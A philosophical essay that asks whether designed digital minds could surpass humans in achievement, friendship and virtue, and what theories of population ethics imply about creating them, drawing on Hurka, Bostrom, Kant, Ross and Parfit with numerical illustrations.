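Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that extra ability doesn't seem to lose its value the way extra money does. An extra $100 does much less for a millionaire than for a pauper, but musically gifted people are, if anything, keener than others to become more musical. Bostrom guesses that this would be true even of people locked in solitary confinement for life with instruments and books, who couldn't gain fame or money from it. It would be odd if improvements were rewarding up to the top of the human range and then suddenly stopped being so.

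He admits that he is relying on anecdotes, and that gifted people may have become so good because they cared more about music to begin with. It's also a long way from "slightly better than the best human musician" to music that makes Mozart sound like muzak. The argument makes the slight improvement attractive, but provides little evidence about how far the improvement could go.

Hurka's theory of beauty gives a more definite reason to think a mind could surpass us, in this case in appreciating beauty. Moore (2024) explains in *Event Summary* that, on this theory, aesthetic value consists in unifying diverse elements, and appreciating it is something like knowing that unity, perhaps with pleasure. A trained musician can hear a new melody once, take it in as a single thing and play it back, while other people hear one note after another. A larger mind might take in a whole opera that way.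 But simple things can be beautiful too, and a human listener may already fully appreciate a good lullaby. Hurka accepts that simplicity and elegance have value, at least in achievements, and isn't certain how to combine this with the value of complexity.

### Can an engineer build a friendship?

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding of personality and interests, and a history of interaction. A designer could reassemble these parts as efficiently as possible, giving digital minds more friends than we have and deeper friendships that last far longer.

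Loyalty seems to have a maximum. Nobody can be more loyal than a person who would never betray her friend, and some humans probably come close. There is more room for improvement in how well friends understand each other, since even couples married for fifty years still surprise each other. Shared history can grow for as long as the friends live, though the thousandth lunch together probably adds less than the tenth.

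Having more friends also causes trouble. Ten friends form 45 pairs, and ten thousand form almost fifty million. Any two of them might quarrel, or need help at the same time. A very fast mind could visit more friends in hospital than we can, but it couldn't take both sides in a quarrel.

A more basic worry is that someone could have loyalty, mutual knowledge and a shared history with another person without having a friend. A bodyguard might be completely loyal to a politician, know her moods perfectly and have spent twenty years at her side, while neither likes the other. Adding affection to the list may not be enough. Suppose an engineer creates two minds with affection, unbreakable loyalty, full knowledge of each other and vivid memories of growing up together. Those memories are false, so the two have no shared history. Even if they then spend a thousand years together, their loyalty won't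 have come from those years, because they would have been just as loyal without them.

Human friends are usually loyal because of what they know about each other and have been through together. Hurka's account of knowledge requires a similar link. A justified true belief counts as knowledge only if the facts that make it true help explain why the person is justified in believing it, and parts connected in this way can be worth more together than separately. If friendship works like this too, an engineer could install all its parts in a mind without producing the good of friendship.

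Superhuman friendship would face that problem only if it formed instantly. Two digital minds could meet as strangers and slowly come to trust each other, as people do, but with far better memories and over several centuries.

### Achievement and nested plans

Shulman and Bostrom base their claims about achievement on Hurka's half of *Games and the Good*, a paper by Hurka and Tasioulas. On Hurka's account, to achieve something is to reach a goal competently and not by luck, and the best achievements are hard ones, reached through many smaller goals arranged in levels. The model is the same as for knowledge, except that means and ends connect the levels. Each goal is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal the person achieves as a means to it, directly or indirectly.

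Suppose a demanding human project, such as developing a vaccine, has ten levels, and each goal above the bottom has exactly two goals directly below it. A superhuman mind completes a project of the same shape with twenty levels. The model gives these values:

| Levels | Goals | Total value | Value per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,217 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 19,922,945 | 19.0 |

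The superhuman project is worth over two thousand times as much as the human one. Nearly all of the difference comes from its having 1,025 times as many goals, since the value per goal only doubles. If 1,025 people each completed a ten-level project, their achievements would together be worth almost half as much as the superhuman one, though no human could fit all of them into one life.

These figures deserve little weight. The model also gives 28 units to a plain chain of seven goals, each a means to the next, so it ranks following a recipe above the branching plan that scored 17. Hurka calls his way of assigning numbers the most simple-minded one available, and he would refine it by counting different kinds of goal. An assembly-line worker, for example, may repeat one movement thousands of times to earn a day's pay. If the million goals in the superhuman project fall into only a few hundred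 kinds, much of its advantage disappears. So achievement, like knowledge, may have a limit that depends on how many different things there are to do. It also has a physical limit, because a mind could never affect some of the stars it can know about.

### What if it isn't difficult?

If a mind could prove, with almost no effort, a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century, would the proof be an achievement?

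Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, would say no. She defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in some product. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has only one arm and finds it very difficult, but not for her. The product needn't have any value, as when someone climbs Everest. She thinks difficulty is good because it exercises the will, which she regards as one of the most characteristic human capacities.

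Shulman and Bostrom's "super-achievers" pursue ever more elaborate projects without their motivation flagging or their attention drifting. Someone who never has to force herself to continue has less use for her will. On Bradford's view, the steady motivation and attention that Shulman and Bostrom present as an advantage might therefore remove part of what makes achievement worth having.

Hurka objects with an example from Bradford's own book, a virtuoso who effortlessly gives a flawless performance of a piece that few other violinists can play. Surely this is a valuable achievement. On Bradford's view, his years of practice have plenty of value, but once he has the skill, there seems to be little reason for him to use it. He would do better to give up the violin and struggle with something new. Hurka instead values the complexity of the task, which doesn't depend on who is doing it, though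 he doesn't deny that Jim's effort might have value too. Hurka's view of the violinist seems better, and if it's right, the effortless proof counts as an achievement.

Someone who sides with Bradford can reply that harder goals remain. A mind that finds our theorems trivial can work on others. In one sense it will never run out. There are only finitely many proofs below any given length but infinitely many theorems, so some theorems always need a longer proof. (Many of these may be about as interesting as adding up enormous numbers.)

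But if effort is what counts, this reply gives the superhuman mind less of an advantage than it seems to. A mathematician and a superhuman mind, each working at the limit of its ability, may be making equal efforts, in which case their tasks are equally difficult for them. To surpass her in this respect, the mind would have to try harder than a human can, or for longer. Perhaps it could, since it might not need sleep. Bradford also values the use of reason that competence involves, and any value in the product, so the superhuman mind could still surpass her in those respects.

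A mind could also create difficulties for itself. Hurka borrows Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A character in Suits's utopia could order a house telepathically, but he builds houses by carpentry because it takes more skill. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, points out that designers could build helpful limitations into artificial minds, and he thinks humans are very unlikely to have just the right ones by chance. We don't teach children to be bad with money so that they will find financial stability more meaningful later. But he allows that overcoming limits we impose on ourselves may add less to our lives than overcoming limits we didn't choose.

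Hurka gives a further reason to think games can't replace everything. He thinks an achievement is better when its goal is good in itself, which is why we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. If pressing a button produces food and cures diseases, people can still go through all the motions of farming and medicine, but feeding or curing people won't be their achievement. Very capable minds might therefore run short of serious problems to solve, such as diseases to cure, even if they were more skilled than any human doctor.

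In his half of *Games and the Good*, Tasioulas argues that the primary good in games is play, not achievement. If so, games may be a better way to spend time in a utopia than Hurka's account suggests. But it is also less obvious that a superhuman chess player gains more from a game than a child absorbed in draughts.

### Can we rank different kinds of mind?

Bradford's view is a form of human-nature perfectionism, which ties a good life to the capacities of one's kind. This is attractive because it explains why knowledge, friendship and achievement are all on the list of goods: they are all excellent uses of human capacities. But von Kriegstein argues that one perfectionist theory of this type can't produce a plausible list.

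It's unclear what the theory implies about nonhuman minds. One could measure how fully each creature realises its own nature. If a human realises 60% of hers and a digital mind realises 95% of its own, the digital mind flourishes more, but neither can exceed 100%. On this version, a superhuman mind could do better than most humans, who fall well short of their potential, but no better than a human who fulfilled hers completely. This fits the view of Shulman and Bostrom, who expect digital minds to go "somewhat beyond humans" in this kind of flourishing, but find it less clear how we would understand *radically* superhuman flourishing.

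But a turtle that does everything a turtle can do also scores 100%, a higher score than nearly any human gets. An engineer could even make a mind whose entire nature was to press a red button once. After one press, it would count as flourishing perfectly, which is no more believable than the case of the mind that wanted fourteen stars to exist.

To avoid this, a perfectionist can say that some natures are better than others. Hurka often notes that humans have powers of reason that other animals lack. If our lives can have value that theirs can't, it must be because of properties we have and they don't, though he doesn't think being distinctive matters for its own sake. But if reason puts our lives above a turtle's, it is hard to deny that much greater powers of reason would put another mind's life above ours. A perfectionist could insist that all rational beings rank equally, but she would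 need to explain why the ranking stops at our level.

A perfectionist could also deny that kinds can be ranked at all. A turtle's life would then be neither better nor worse than ours, nor equally good. Bostrom accepts that some lives may be too different to compare, and claims only that *some* possible posthuman lives would be very good. By "posthuman" he means a being whose capacity for health, thought or emotion greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. His story of the 170-year-old also challenges the idea that kinds are incomparable. In the early stages, her knee stops hurting, she remembers names more easily and she takes up the saxophone. Her life is plainly getting better. The later stages introduce new languages and art forms that no unenhanced person could follow. If every step is an improvement on the one before, the last life is better than the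 first. A perfectionist who denies this has to say that the stages stop being comparable at some point, though she might reasonably add that the point isn't sharp.

### Good for them, or good for us?

Bostrom distinguishes the claim that it could be very good to be posthuman from the claim that it could be very good *for us to become* posthuman. He considers three grounds on which someone might accept the first but reject the second: personal identity, commitments to particular people or projects, and ways of life.

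Nicholas Agar is a philosopher who resists radical enhancement, and one reply associated with him is that goods too far from ours lose their value for us. Consider a woman who loves playing in a jazz band with her friends. Someone offers her an art form that is better by every measure, but she could enjoy it only if she changed so much that jazz bored her and she had nothing to say to the band. She can believe that the new life would be excellent for whoever lived it, and still see nothing in it for herself. (Agar also has an argument against creating posthumans based on the claims they would have on our resources, but that is a different point.)

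Bostrom's best answer is a comparison with childhood. A child can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, but he would be wrong to conclude that he has no reason to want it in his life. We may be in the same position with emotions we can't yet have. According to Shores (2009), Bostrom also denies that our present needs must stay the same. A farmer doesn't have to remain a farmer, and someone who needs sleep now might not always need it.

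The comparison shows that failing to see the value of something is weak evidence that it has none for us, but not that the woman should accept the offer. Most children become adults, and the adults around them have already made the change and can tell them about it. Bostrom opens his essay with Berkeley's guess that anyone who knew what it was to be an angel for an hour would hate to come back, even to the brightest throne in the world. But nobody has been an angel, and someone who came to love different things after the change might say she was glad whether or not she had gained anything by her old standards.

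The disagreement matters most for people deciding whether to transform themselves. A mind created from scratch has no human range of capacities to leave behind. Its friendships and proofs can be good for it even if no human could follow them, just as a person who finds cricket unbearable can see that a lifetime of it was good for a cricketer. Seeing this doesn't make her want to play, or by itself give her a reason to bring more cricketers into the world.

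## Could a mind be more virtuous than any human?

Hurka's list of the best things in life also includes virtue, and Shulman and Bostrom think humans are easy to surpass in it. Every human adult has lied to someone or let someone down, but a digital mind could begin its life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation to do what is right, and then never do anything wrong.

A mind's virtue depends on what it notices, believes and wants, and on how it would act in difficult circumstances, as well as on what it has done. Having done nothing wrong isn't enough, since that is also true of a newborn baby.

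### The parts of virtue

A man is at dinner with a friend who has just lost her job and is pretending to be cheerful. To treat her well, he has to notice that something is wrong and judge whether she would want to talk about it. He also has to care enough to help, and keep listening at midnight when he would rather go home. So his virtue involves moral perception, judgement, motivation and steadiness under temptation.

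Perception probably has the most room to grow. A human can notice the distress of a few people around a table, but she can't follow the lives of everyone affected by what she buys. When an earthquake kills ten thousand people, nobody grieves ten thousand times as much as they would for one death. A mind with far more attention might respond to each victim as we respond to a friend.

No mind can do better on a single moral question, such as whether to keep a promise, than get it right. But a larger mind could be right about many more questions, including ones that defeat us, such as how a law will affect millions of people over a century. This assumes that moral questions have right answers and that a designer could give the mind those answers or the ability to find them. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, mentions that Heinrich Himmler believed morality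 required the extermination of the Jews, so Himmler might have seen suppressing sympathy for them as a moral improvement. If a designer with such beliefs gave them to a mind that always did what it thought right, that mind would be far more dangerous than a weak-willed human who held them. Less extreme designers could also mistake what suits them for what is right, for example by making minds that happily accept human privileges.

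A mind that always does the right thing for the right reasons has reached the maximum for motivation. Many decent people manage this for an afternoon, but no human manages it for a lifetime, so a designed mind could be better than any of us.

Steadiness is different because it requires something to resist. Courage needs danger, and a digital mind with backup copies in several countries would risk little by sending a robot body into a burning building. Someone who never wants more wine than is good for her has no use for temperance. Repentance requires having done something wrong, so a sinless mind couldn't repent. A better design may remove the need for these virtues instead of perfecting them.

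### Kant on virtue and holiness

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant treats all virtue this way. He defines fortitude as the power and resolve to resist a strong but unjust opponent, and virtue as fortitude against our own inclinations when they pull us away from our duty. For example, someone might badly want to enjoy himself but reluctantly cancel his plans so that he can look after his sick father.

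Kant contrasts this with a holy being, which can't be tempted to do wrong. A holy being has no inclinations to overcome, so it doesn't need virtue. On this definition, Shulman and Bostrom's mind wouldn't be virtuous at all, so it couldn't be more virtuous than a human.

Kant seems to think that holiness is at least as good as virtue. He admits that virtue can seem better, but he calls this an illusion. We can measure moral strength only by the obstacles it overcomes, and we wrongly infer that the obstacles make it great. Similarly, we might learn how strong a bridge is by driving heavier and heavier lorries across it, but a bridge that never carries a lorry may be just as strong. Kant's distinction therefore supports the objection that a perfect mind would lack virtue in one sense, but not the conclusion that it would be worse than us.

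Kant also gives a reason to doubt untested goodness. He observes that many people who have lived long, blameless lives may just have been lucky enough to escape temptation, and that nobody can be certain of his own motives. He adds that good habits not based on firm principles may fail under a new temptation. A designed mind might behave perfectly for years in situations its designers foresaw and still have only such habits. To be superhumanly virtuous, it would also have to act well in situations nobody had foreseen, and its clean record would be weak evidence that it would do so.

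### Is hard-won goodness worth more?

Unlike Kant, the philosopher of religion John Hick thought that struggle makes goodness more valuable. He argued that a good God would allow evil because people need a world with real temptation and suffering to develop good characters. According to *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick*, EBSCO's summary of his book, this argument assumes that someone who becomes good by facing temptations and eventually mastering them is good in a richer and more valuable sense than someone created innocent or virtuous. In his view, God can't create this goodness directly, because it has to come from people's own free responses. *God and the Problem of Evil*, an essay critical of Hick, notes that he admits that ranking this kind of goodness higher is a value judgement.

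Many people think virtue deserves more credit when it is harder to achieve. A man who grew up among thieves and made himself honest seems to deserve some credit that a man with honest parents doesn't. Philosophers have long disagreed about how virtue relates to struggle. Aristotle thought of virtue as a harmony that makes right action effortless, while the medieval philosopher Peter Abelard saw it as the will's ability to win an inner fight.

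However, the judgement is less attractive when the temptation is ugly. Suppose two nurses look after the same difficult patient. One often feels an urge to slap him and always overcomes it, and the other never does feel that urge. We may admire the first nurse's self-control, but we wouldn't think better of the second nurse if she developed the urge too. Self-control is a good response to a bad desire, but that doesn't make it good to have the desire. Shiller makes a similar point when he says that we don't consider ourselves lucky to be rash or cruel.

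Even if struggle did add value without limit, a designed mind could still be more virtuous than any human. An engineer could give it an extremely strong urge to torture people and a will just strong enough to resist, so that every day it overcame a stronger temptation than any human ever has. Hick could reply that he values the process of mastering temptation and outgrowing it, not an endless struggle. This is a better view, but a designed mind could also start with ordinary faults and overcome them through its own choices.

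Hick uses the value of earned virtue to justify the amount and distribution of suffering now in the world. Hemmingsen (2019), in *Soul-making and social progress*, argues that this commits him to condemning even changes for the better. If crime fell, for example, people would have fewer chances to be brave or to resist joining a gang, but it would be strange to regret the drop in crime. Many religious believers face a related puzzle, because they think nobody can sin in heaven. If the ability to sin is so valuable, it's odd that the best possible existence lacks it.

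A defender of Hick can answer that the people in heaven earned their goodness on Earth, whereas a designer gives a mind its character. But nobody chooses where their character comes from. A woman may be patient because of her genes and her calm parents. If she later worked to become more patient, she did so because she already cared about patience. Humans do usually shape their own characters to some extent through years of practice and choice, which a mind in its first minute has not done. After fifty years of making its own decisions, it might have shaped its character as much as any human has.

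### The freedom to fall

Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objects to perfect goodness for a different reason. He was responding to the argument that we should use drugs or genetic changes to make people more moral because a few malicious people might soon be able to kill millions. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand but free to fall. Harris thinks the ability to stand is worthless without the freedom to fall, and says he wouldn't want to give up freedom even for survival. If he is right, a mind that can't do wrong deserves no credit for acting well.

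*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* finds Harris often inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters, but regards his claims that autonomy requires it and that virtue requires it as compatible. The two claims still have different implications for a perfect mind. If virtue requires the freedom to fall, a mind without it has no virtue, but if only autonomy does, the mind could be perfectly virtuous while lacking autonomy.

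Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend moral enhancement by arguing that it would not take away people's freedom. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine what they do, then a change that causes them always to do what they think is good leaves them as free as before. If people can't be free under those conditions, then free people will always be able to resist the change, so it will never be completely effective. When we say that an honest friend couldn't steal from us, we mean that she would never want to, not that something would stop her.

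*Enharrisment*, their later reply to Harris, distinguishes this from the "God Machine", an imagined device that intervenes when someone is about to do something terrible. The paper accepts that such a machine would take away freedom and denies that it would be a moral enhancement, though it might still be justified by other values, such as well-being.

The dilemma is a good defence of freedom, but half of it is a problem for Shulman and Bostrom. If causes can't determine a free choice, no engineer can guarantee that a free mind will always choose well. The mind might be far more reliable than any human, but its motivation couldn't be perfect.

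It also matters how a designer makes a mind good. Douglas accepts that giving someone a powerful new desire to donate to charity could restrict the freedom of their true self. But he thinks that weakening the emotional biases in someone's moral reasoning would make them freer to be moral. In another of his examples, a judge who grew up in a racist environment knows that his feelings still push him towards harsher sentences for African-American defendants. A drug that weakened this bias would make it easier for him to act on his own sincere judgement, and it's hard to see what freedom he would lose. A mind with an irresistible urge to follow a list of rules would be more like the donor, while a mind built without bias or cruelty would be like the judge after taking the drug, and its goodness seems to be its own.

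Douglas adds that freedom can be worth giving up. If we see someone about to commit murder, we should stop him, even though this restricts his freedom to do evil. This is a good reason to make minds harmless, but it doesn't show that harmless minds are virtuous.

### Hurka on loving the good

Hurka defines virtue without mentioning temptation in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001). He begins with goods such as pleasure, knowledge and achievement, and evils such as pain. On his account, it is good to love what is good for its own sake, by wanting it, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it, and good to hate what is evil. Loving evil, as a sadist does when he enjoys someone's pain, is itself evil, and so is hating what is good. Virtue consists of the good attitudes and vice of the evil ones.

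These attitudes should also be in proportion to how good or bad their objects are. If a driver hits a pedestrian and worries more about the scratch on his car than about her broken leg, he is right to dislike both, but he cares about them in the wrong proportions.

On this account, virtue has a ceiling in one respect, which is how well a mind divides its concern between goods. Suppose one good is twice as great as another, and a mind has 90 units of concern to divide between them. The best division is 60 for the greater good and 30 for the lesser. Greater intelligence cannot improve on this division, and a sensible human can also reach it in simple cases. Loving both goods more intensely might add some value, but each increase plausibly adds less than the one before.

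A mind could still be more virtuous than us by responding to more things, or to greater ones. It might be glad about a million people's successes, while a human can follow only a few hundred. If there were pleasures or discoveries far better than ours, loving them could be better than loving anything we can love now.

Hurka's account also lets attitudes be the objects of other attitudes. If Anna is happy, it is good that Ben is glad about it, and good that Clara is glad that Ben is glad. Hurka holds that an attitude is always worth less than its object. Suppose each is worth half as much. If Anna's pleasure is worth 10, Ben's attitude is worth 5 and Clara's 2.5, and however long the series goes on, the attitudes can't be worth more than 10 altogether. The first two provide 7.5, so a mind that could keep track of fifty levels would gain less than 2.5 from the other forty-eight.

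### How much would superhuman virtue add?

If an attitude is worth less than its object, virtue is a fairly modest good. Compassion for someone with a toothache is good, but not as good as the toothache is bad, so it would be better to have neither than both. When one mind responds to one pain or pleasure, even a perfectly virtuous response adds less value than the pain takes away or the pleasure adds.

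But this limits only the value of each individual attitude. If a billion digital minds felt compassion for the same toothache, the combined value of their compassion might exceed the badness of the pain. It would be absurd to welcome the toothache for that reason. A defender of Hurka's account could avoid this by limiting the combined value of attitudes towards the same thing, but then each additional virtuous mind would add less value.

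The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross valued virtue much more highly than pleasure. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he compares two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one where everyone is thoroughly virtuous and one where everyone is highly vicious. He thinks the virtuous world is clearly better, so pleasure can't be the only good. This comparison shows only that virtue has some value, but Ross also thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical, because it resembles the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

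The invented numbers below show how extreme this is. Each population has a thousand members.

| Population | Virtue of each | Pleasure of each | Total virtue | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saints with modest pleasures | 50 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Blissful minds without virtue | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Blissful minds, slightly less saintly | 49 | 1,000 | 49,000 | 1,000,000 |

A hedonist who accepts the total view thinks the two blissful populations are equally good and each contains a hundred times as much value as the saints. If we add up virtue in the same way and rank it as Ross did, the saints come first, the slightly less saintly minds second and the minds without virtue last. Making the blissful minds a million times happier would not change this order. Many people would agree that the saints are better than the minds without virtue, but it is much harder to believe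 that they are better than the slightly less saintly minds, who have 2% less virtue and a hundred times as much pleasure.

Even on Ross's ranking, the best outcome might not require superhuman virtue. Sixty thousand minds with a virtue of 1 each would have more total virtue than the thousand saints. To rank the saints higher, one would have to say that great virtue is also better than any amount of slight virtue, or that virtue isn't simply additive across lives.

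Great suffering makes Ross's ranking even harder to accept. Suppose a doctor could either cure a million people of an agonising disease or make one miser slightly more generous. If virtue outranks both pleasure and relief from pain, she should help the miser. John Henry Newman accepted a similarly extreme ranking of sin and pain, but few people would agree with the doctor's choice. Ross's claim was about pleasure, so someone could accept it and still say that terrible pain can outweigh a little virtue. They would then have to explain why relieving agony can outweigh virtue when ecstasy can't.

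A saint who accepts the ranking also seems odd, because a compassionate person would want the doctor to cure the million. She would probably agree at once to become slightly less virtuous herself if that would make it happen.

Ross later changed his view, arguing in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939) that virtue and pleasure are good in different senses. Virtue is good because it is worthy of admiration, while other people's innocent pleasures are good only because it is fitting to be satisfied that they exist. He thought one's own pleasure wasn't good even in this sense, although everyone naturally wants it. If he was right, virtue and pleasure don't belong on a single scale, so neither can be infinitely far above the other. We could admire the saints and be glad for the blissful minds, but that wouldn't settle which of them to create.

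### Dietrich's argument for morally better machines

Some philosophers think the possibility of more virtuous minds gives us a duty to build them. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich (2011) argues that we should create machines morally better than us and then let humanity die out. Shiller reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks artificial minds could have better lives. Dietrich's argument could apply even if the machines were no happier than we are.

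Dietrich starts from the way children learn to be good. A child discovers that other people have fears and hopes like hers, and realises that since she matters, they matter too. Dietrich calls this the "Copernican turn", because the child stops treating herself as the centre of the universe. The further someone takes it, the more moral she is. He thinks we have a duty to keep getting better at morality because, unlike in mathematics, failing to improve is wrong: it means continuing to hurt others.

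Dietrich doubts that humans can get much better. He argues that evolution gave us strong preferences for our own relatives, for our own group and for mating, and that these lead to child abuse, racism and rape. Machines wouldn't have this ancestry. They would still need sympathy, but he expects this to be fairly easy to produce. He thinks any machine with human-level intelligence would almost certainly be conscious, and that a conscious machine which had made the Copernican turn would feel sympathy for others. It would see that slavery is wrong as soon as it considered the idea, while humans took thousands of years.

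The evolutionary part of this argument is weak. Dietrich cites no studies for his claims about child abuse and rape, and the idea that rape is an adaptation is very controversial. Even if evolution gave us these tendencies, we might still be able to learn to control them. He says education and a good upbringing don't work, but he also cites the rejection of slavery as moral progress, and that happened far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

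Dietrich's account of sympathy also leaves out the hardest step, which is getting the machine to treat other people's feelings as important. A con artist may understand his victims' fears and hopes very well and still not care about them. Dietrich accepts that intelligence alone doesn't produce concern for others, since there are plenty of intelligent, evil people, but he doesn't explain how a designer would add it.

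Much of the proposal's appeal is that better machines would avoid harming people and other animals. A hedonist can value this too, because it means less suffering. The machines' virtue gives us a further reason to create them only if virtue is good in itself, and this reason is much stronger on Ross's early view than on Hurka's.

Dietrich also moves too quickly from a duty to improve ourselves to a duty to create someone better. A liar ought to become more honest, but he doesn't fulfil this duty by raising an honest daughter, however good her honesty is.

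## What do theories of population ethics say about creating such minds?

One possible reason to create better minds is that the world would be better with them in it. Theories of population ethics disagree about whether it would be, because they compare populations differently. Suppose 1,000 units of energy and materials could support any one of the populations below. None of their members exists yet, and the numbers are illustrative.

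| Population | Number | Well-being of each | Cost of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Superhuman minds | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Simple minds | 200,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 200,000 | 1 |

The humans have excellent lives, while the simple minds have lives barely worth living. (How well-being really grows with the size of a mind is a separate question.)

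On the total view, the superhuman minds are ten times as good as the humans, but the simple minds are better still. So the total view supports creating superhuman minds only if slightly happy ones would take too many resources to create. Philosophers devised many of the rival theories to stop populations like the simple minds from ranking first. These theories do so, but some also imply that excellent human lives can make the world worse.

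### The average view

On the average view, an outcome is better if the average well-being of everyone who ever lives is higher. The superhuman minds now rank first and the simple minds last. One superhuman mind living alone would be exactly as good as ten billion such minds, because the number of minds doesn't matter for its own sake.

Suppose the ten superhuman minds already exist, and someone could add a hundred humans with excellent lives. The humans would be glad to be alive and wouldn't affect anyone else, but average welfare would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. Adding a single mind in agony, at −10,000, would lower it only to about 8,200. The average view therefore implies that it would be better to add the mind in agony than the happy humans. In *Population axiology*, Greaves describes the general problem, called the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better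 than adding people with good ones. If the existing minds are at 10,000, those good lives could be the best that humans have ever had.

The example also leaves out everyone else who ever lives. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that if our choice leaves enough other people unaffected, many theories, including the average view, rank outcomes almost as if each new life added its own amount of value. Say a million other people have lives averaging 60. A new life raises the overall average only if it is above 60, and the further above 60 it is, the more the average rises. So the average view ranks outcomes in nearly the same way as if we subtracted 60 from each new life and added up the results.

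### Critical-level views

Critical-level views directly subtract a fixed number, the critical level, from each person's well-being. If *n* people have average well-being *w*, and the critical level is *c*, the value of the outcome is *n* × (*w* − *c*). With a critical level of 50, the value is 100 × 50 = 5,000 for the humans, 10 × 9,950 = 99,500 for the superhuman minds, and 200,000 × −49 = −9.8 million for the simple minds.

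On this view, a world of simple minds is far worse than an empty one, even though each of them has a life worth living. It is even worse than a world of 900 minds in agony, each at −10,000, which scores about −9 million. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) thought it unfair to call this conclusion sadistic, because people who accept it would still regret that anyone was suffering. But he couldn't see how the view could be true.

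A lower critical level makes this result less extreme but brings back the original problem. At a level of 0.1, each simple mind adds 0.9, and the simple minds rank first again. No critical-level view avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) explain in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* that avoiding the first requires a level above zero, while avoiding the second requires a level of exactly zero.

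It's also unclear who should choose the level. A mind at 10,000 might find an excellent human life about as drab as we find muzak and potatoes, and might propose a level of 500. The hundred human lives would then have a total value of −40,000. Someone who prefers 50 would have to explain why the human standard is the right one.

Critical-range views are a more cautious alternative. According to *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, adding a life above the range improves the world on these views, while adding a life inside it results in a population we can't rank against the original. If the range ran from 50 to 500 and an excellent human life fell inside it, adding that life would make the world neither better nor worse, but wouldn't leave it exactly as good either.

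### Number-dampened views

In 1983, Hurka proposed that an extra life should matter less when many people exist. A number-dampened view multiplies average well-being by a factor that grows with each added person, but by less each time. For example, the first person might add 1 to the factor, the second 0.99, the third 0.99², and so on, in which case the factor approaches 100 but never reaches it.

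For the hundred humans, the factor is about 63.4, so their value is about 6,340. For the ten superhuman minds, the factor is 9.56, so their value is about 95,600. The simple minds have a factor of almost 100, but their average is only 1, so their value is about 100, and adding trillions more of them would never raise it above 100.

The ranking is close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones, so it has the average view's problem too. Adding a hundred humans to the ten superhuman minds lowers the value from 95,600 to about 66,900, while adding the mind in agony instead lowers it only to about 85,600. Bossert and colleagues prove that the problem is more general. They consider a broad family of theories that includes both critical-level and number-dampened views, and assume that inequality within any fixed group becomes negligible once enough other people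 exist. Every theory in the family that meets this assumption and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

Parfit also objected that if each extra life matters less, so does each extra life of agony, and the millionth victim hardly matters at all. Applying diminishing value only to good lives avoids this, but it leads to a result that Beard and Kaczmarek call absurd in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. Suppose one life in every thousand has a welfare of −100 and the rest have a welfare of 100. In a world of 1,000 people, the good lives are together worth nearly 10,000 and the bad life −100. In a world of 200,000, the good lives are still worth only about 10,000, but the 200 bad ones are worth −20,000, so a good world becomes terrible just by getting bigger. On this view, it could be good that there is life on Earth but bad if many other planets had life exactly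 as good.

The philosopher Ted Sider described a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without implying that adding good lives makes things worse. It ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each slightly less weight than the one before. If a superhuman mind has a weight of 1 and a human has a weight of 0.99, taking 50 units of well-being from the human and giving them to the superhuman mind adds 50 and loses 49.5, so under this theory it makes the world better. Greaves calls the theory profoundly anti-egalitarian. Sider never seriously proposed it and only wanted to show that such a theory was possible.

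### Better lives or more efficient ones?

If the superhuman minds have a welfare level of 10,000, creating them is better than creating the humans on all four main views. If their level is only 800, the total view gives a different answer from the other three.

| View | Humans | Superhuman minds at 10,000 | Superhuman minds at 800 | Simple minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 100,000 | 8,000 | 200,000 |
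| Average | 100 | 10,000 | 800 | 1 |
| Critical level of 50 | 5,000 | 99,500 | 7,500 | −9,800,000 |
| Number-dampened | 6,340 | 95,600 | 7,650 | 100 |

A superhuman mind with 800 units of well-being has a life eight times as good as an excellent human life, but it needs ten times the resources. Humans produce 10 units of well-being per unit of resources, while these minds produce only 8. When resources are fixed, only well-being per unit of resources matters on the total view.

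Fewer, better lives have an advantage on the other views. A critical level of 50 subtracts 50 for each life, which comes to 5,000 for the hundred humans but only 500 for the ten superhuman minds. On the number-dampened view, the hundredth human adds 0.37 to the factor, while the tenth superhuman mind adds 0.91. On the average view, the number of lives the budget supports doesn't matter, so efficiency doesn't either.

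These verdicts are sensitive to the assumed numbers. Creating the humans is better on the critical-level view if the critical level is below about 22. It is also better on the number-dampened view if the budget is only 100 units, because ten humans are then worth about 956 and a single superhuman mind is worth 800. Even on the average view, creating the humans is better if there are a million other people whose lives average 10.

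Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for minds that are efficient at turning resources into well-being. It therefore covers the simple minds, which produce 200 units of well-being per unit of resources, but not the superhuman minds, which have 800 units of well-being each. So an argument for creating super-beneficiaries isn't automatically an argument for creating minds with wonderful lives.

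### Person-affecting views

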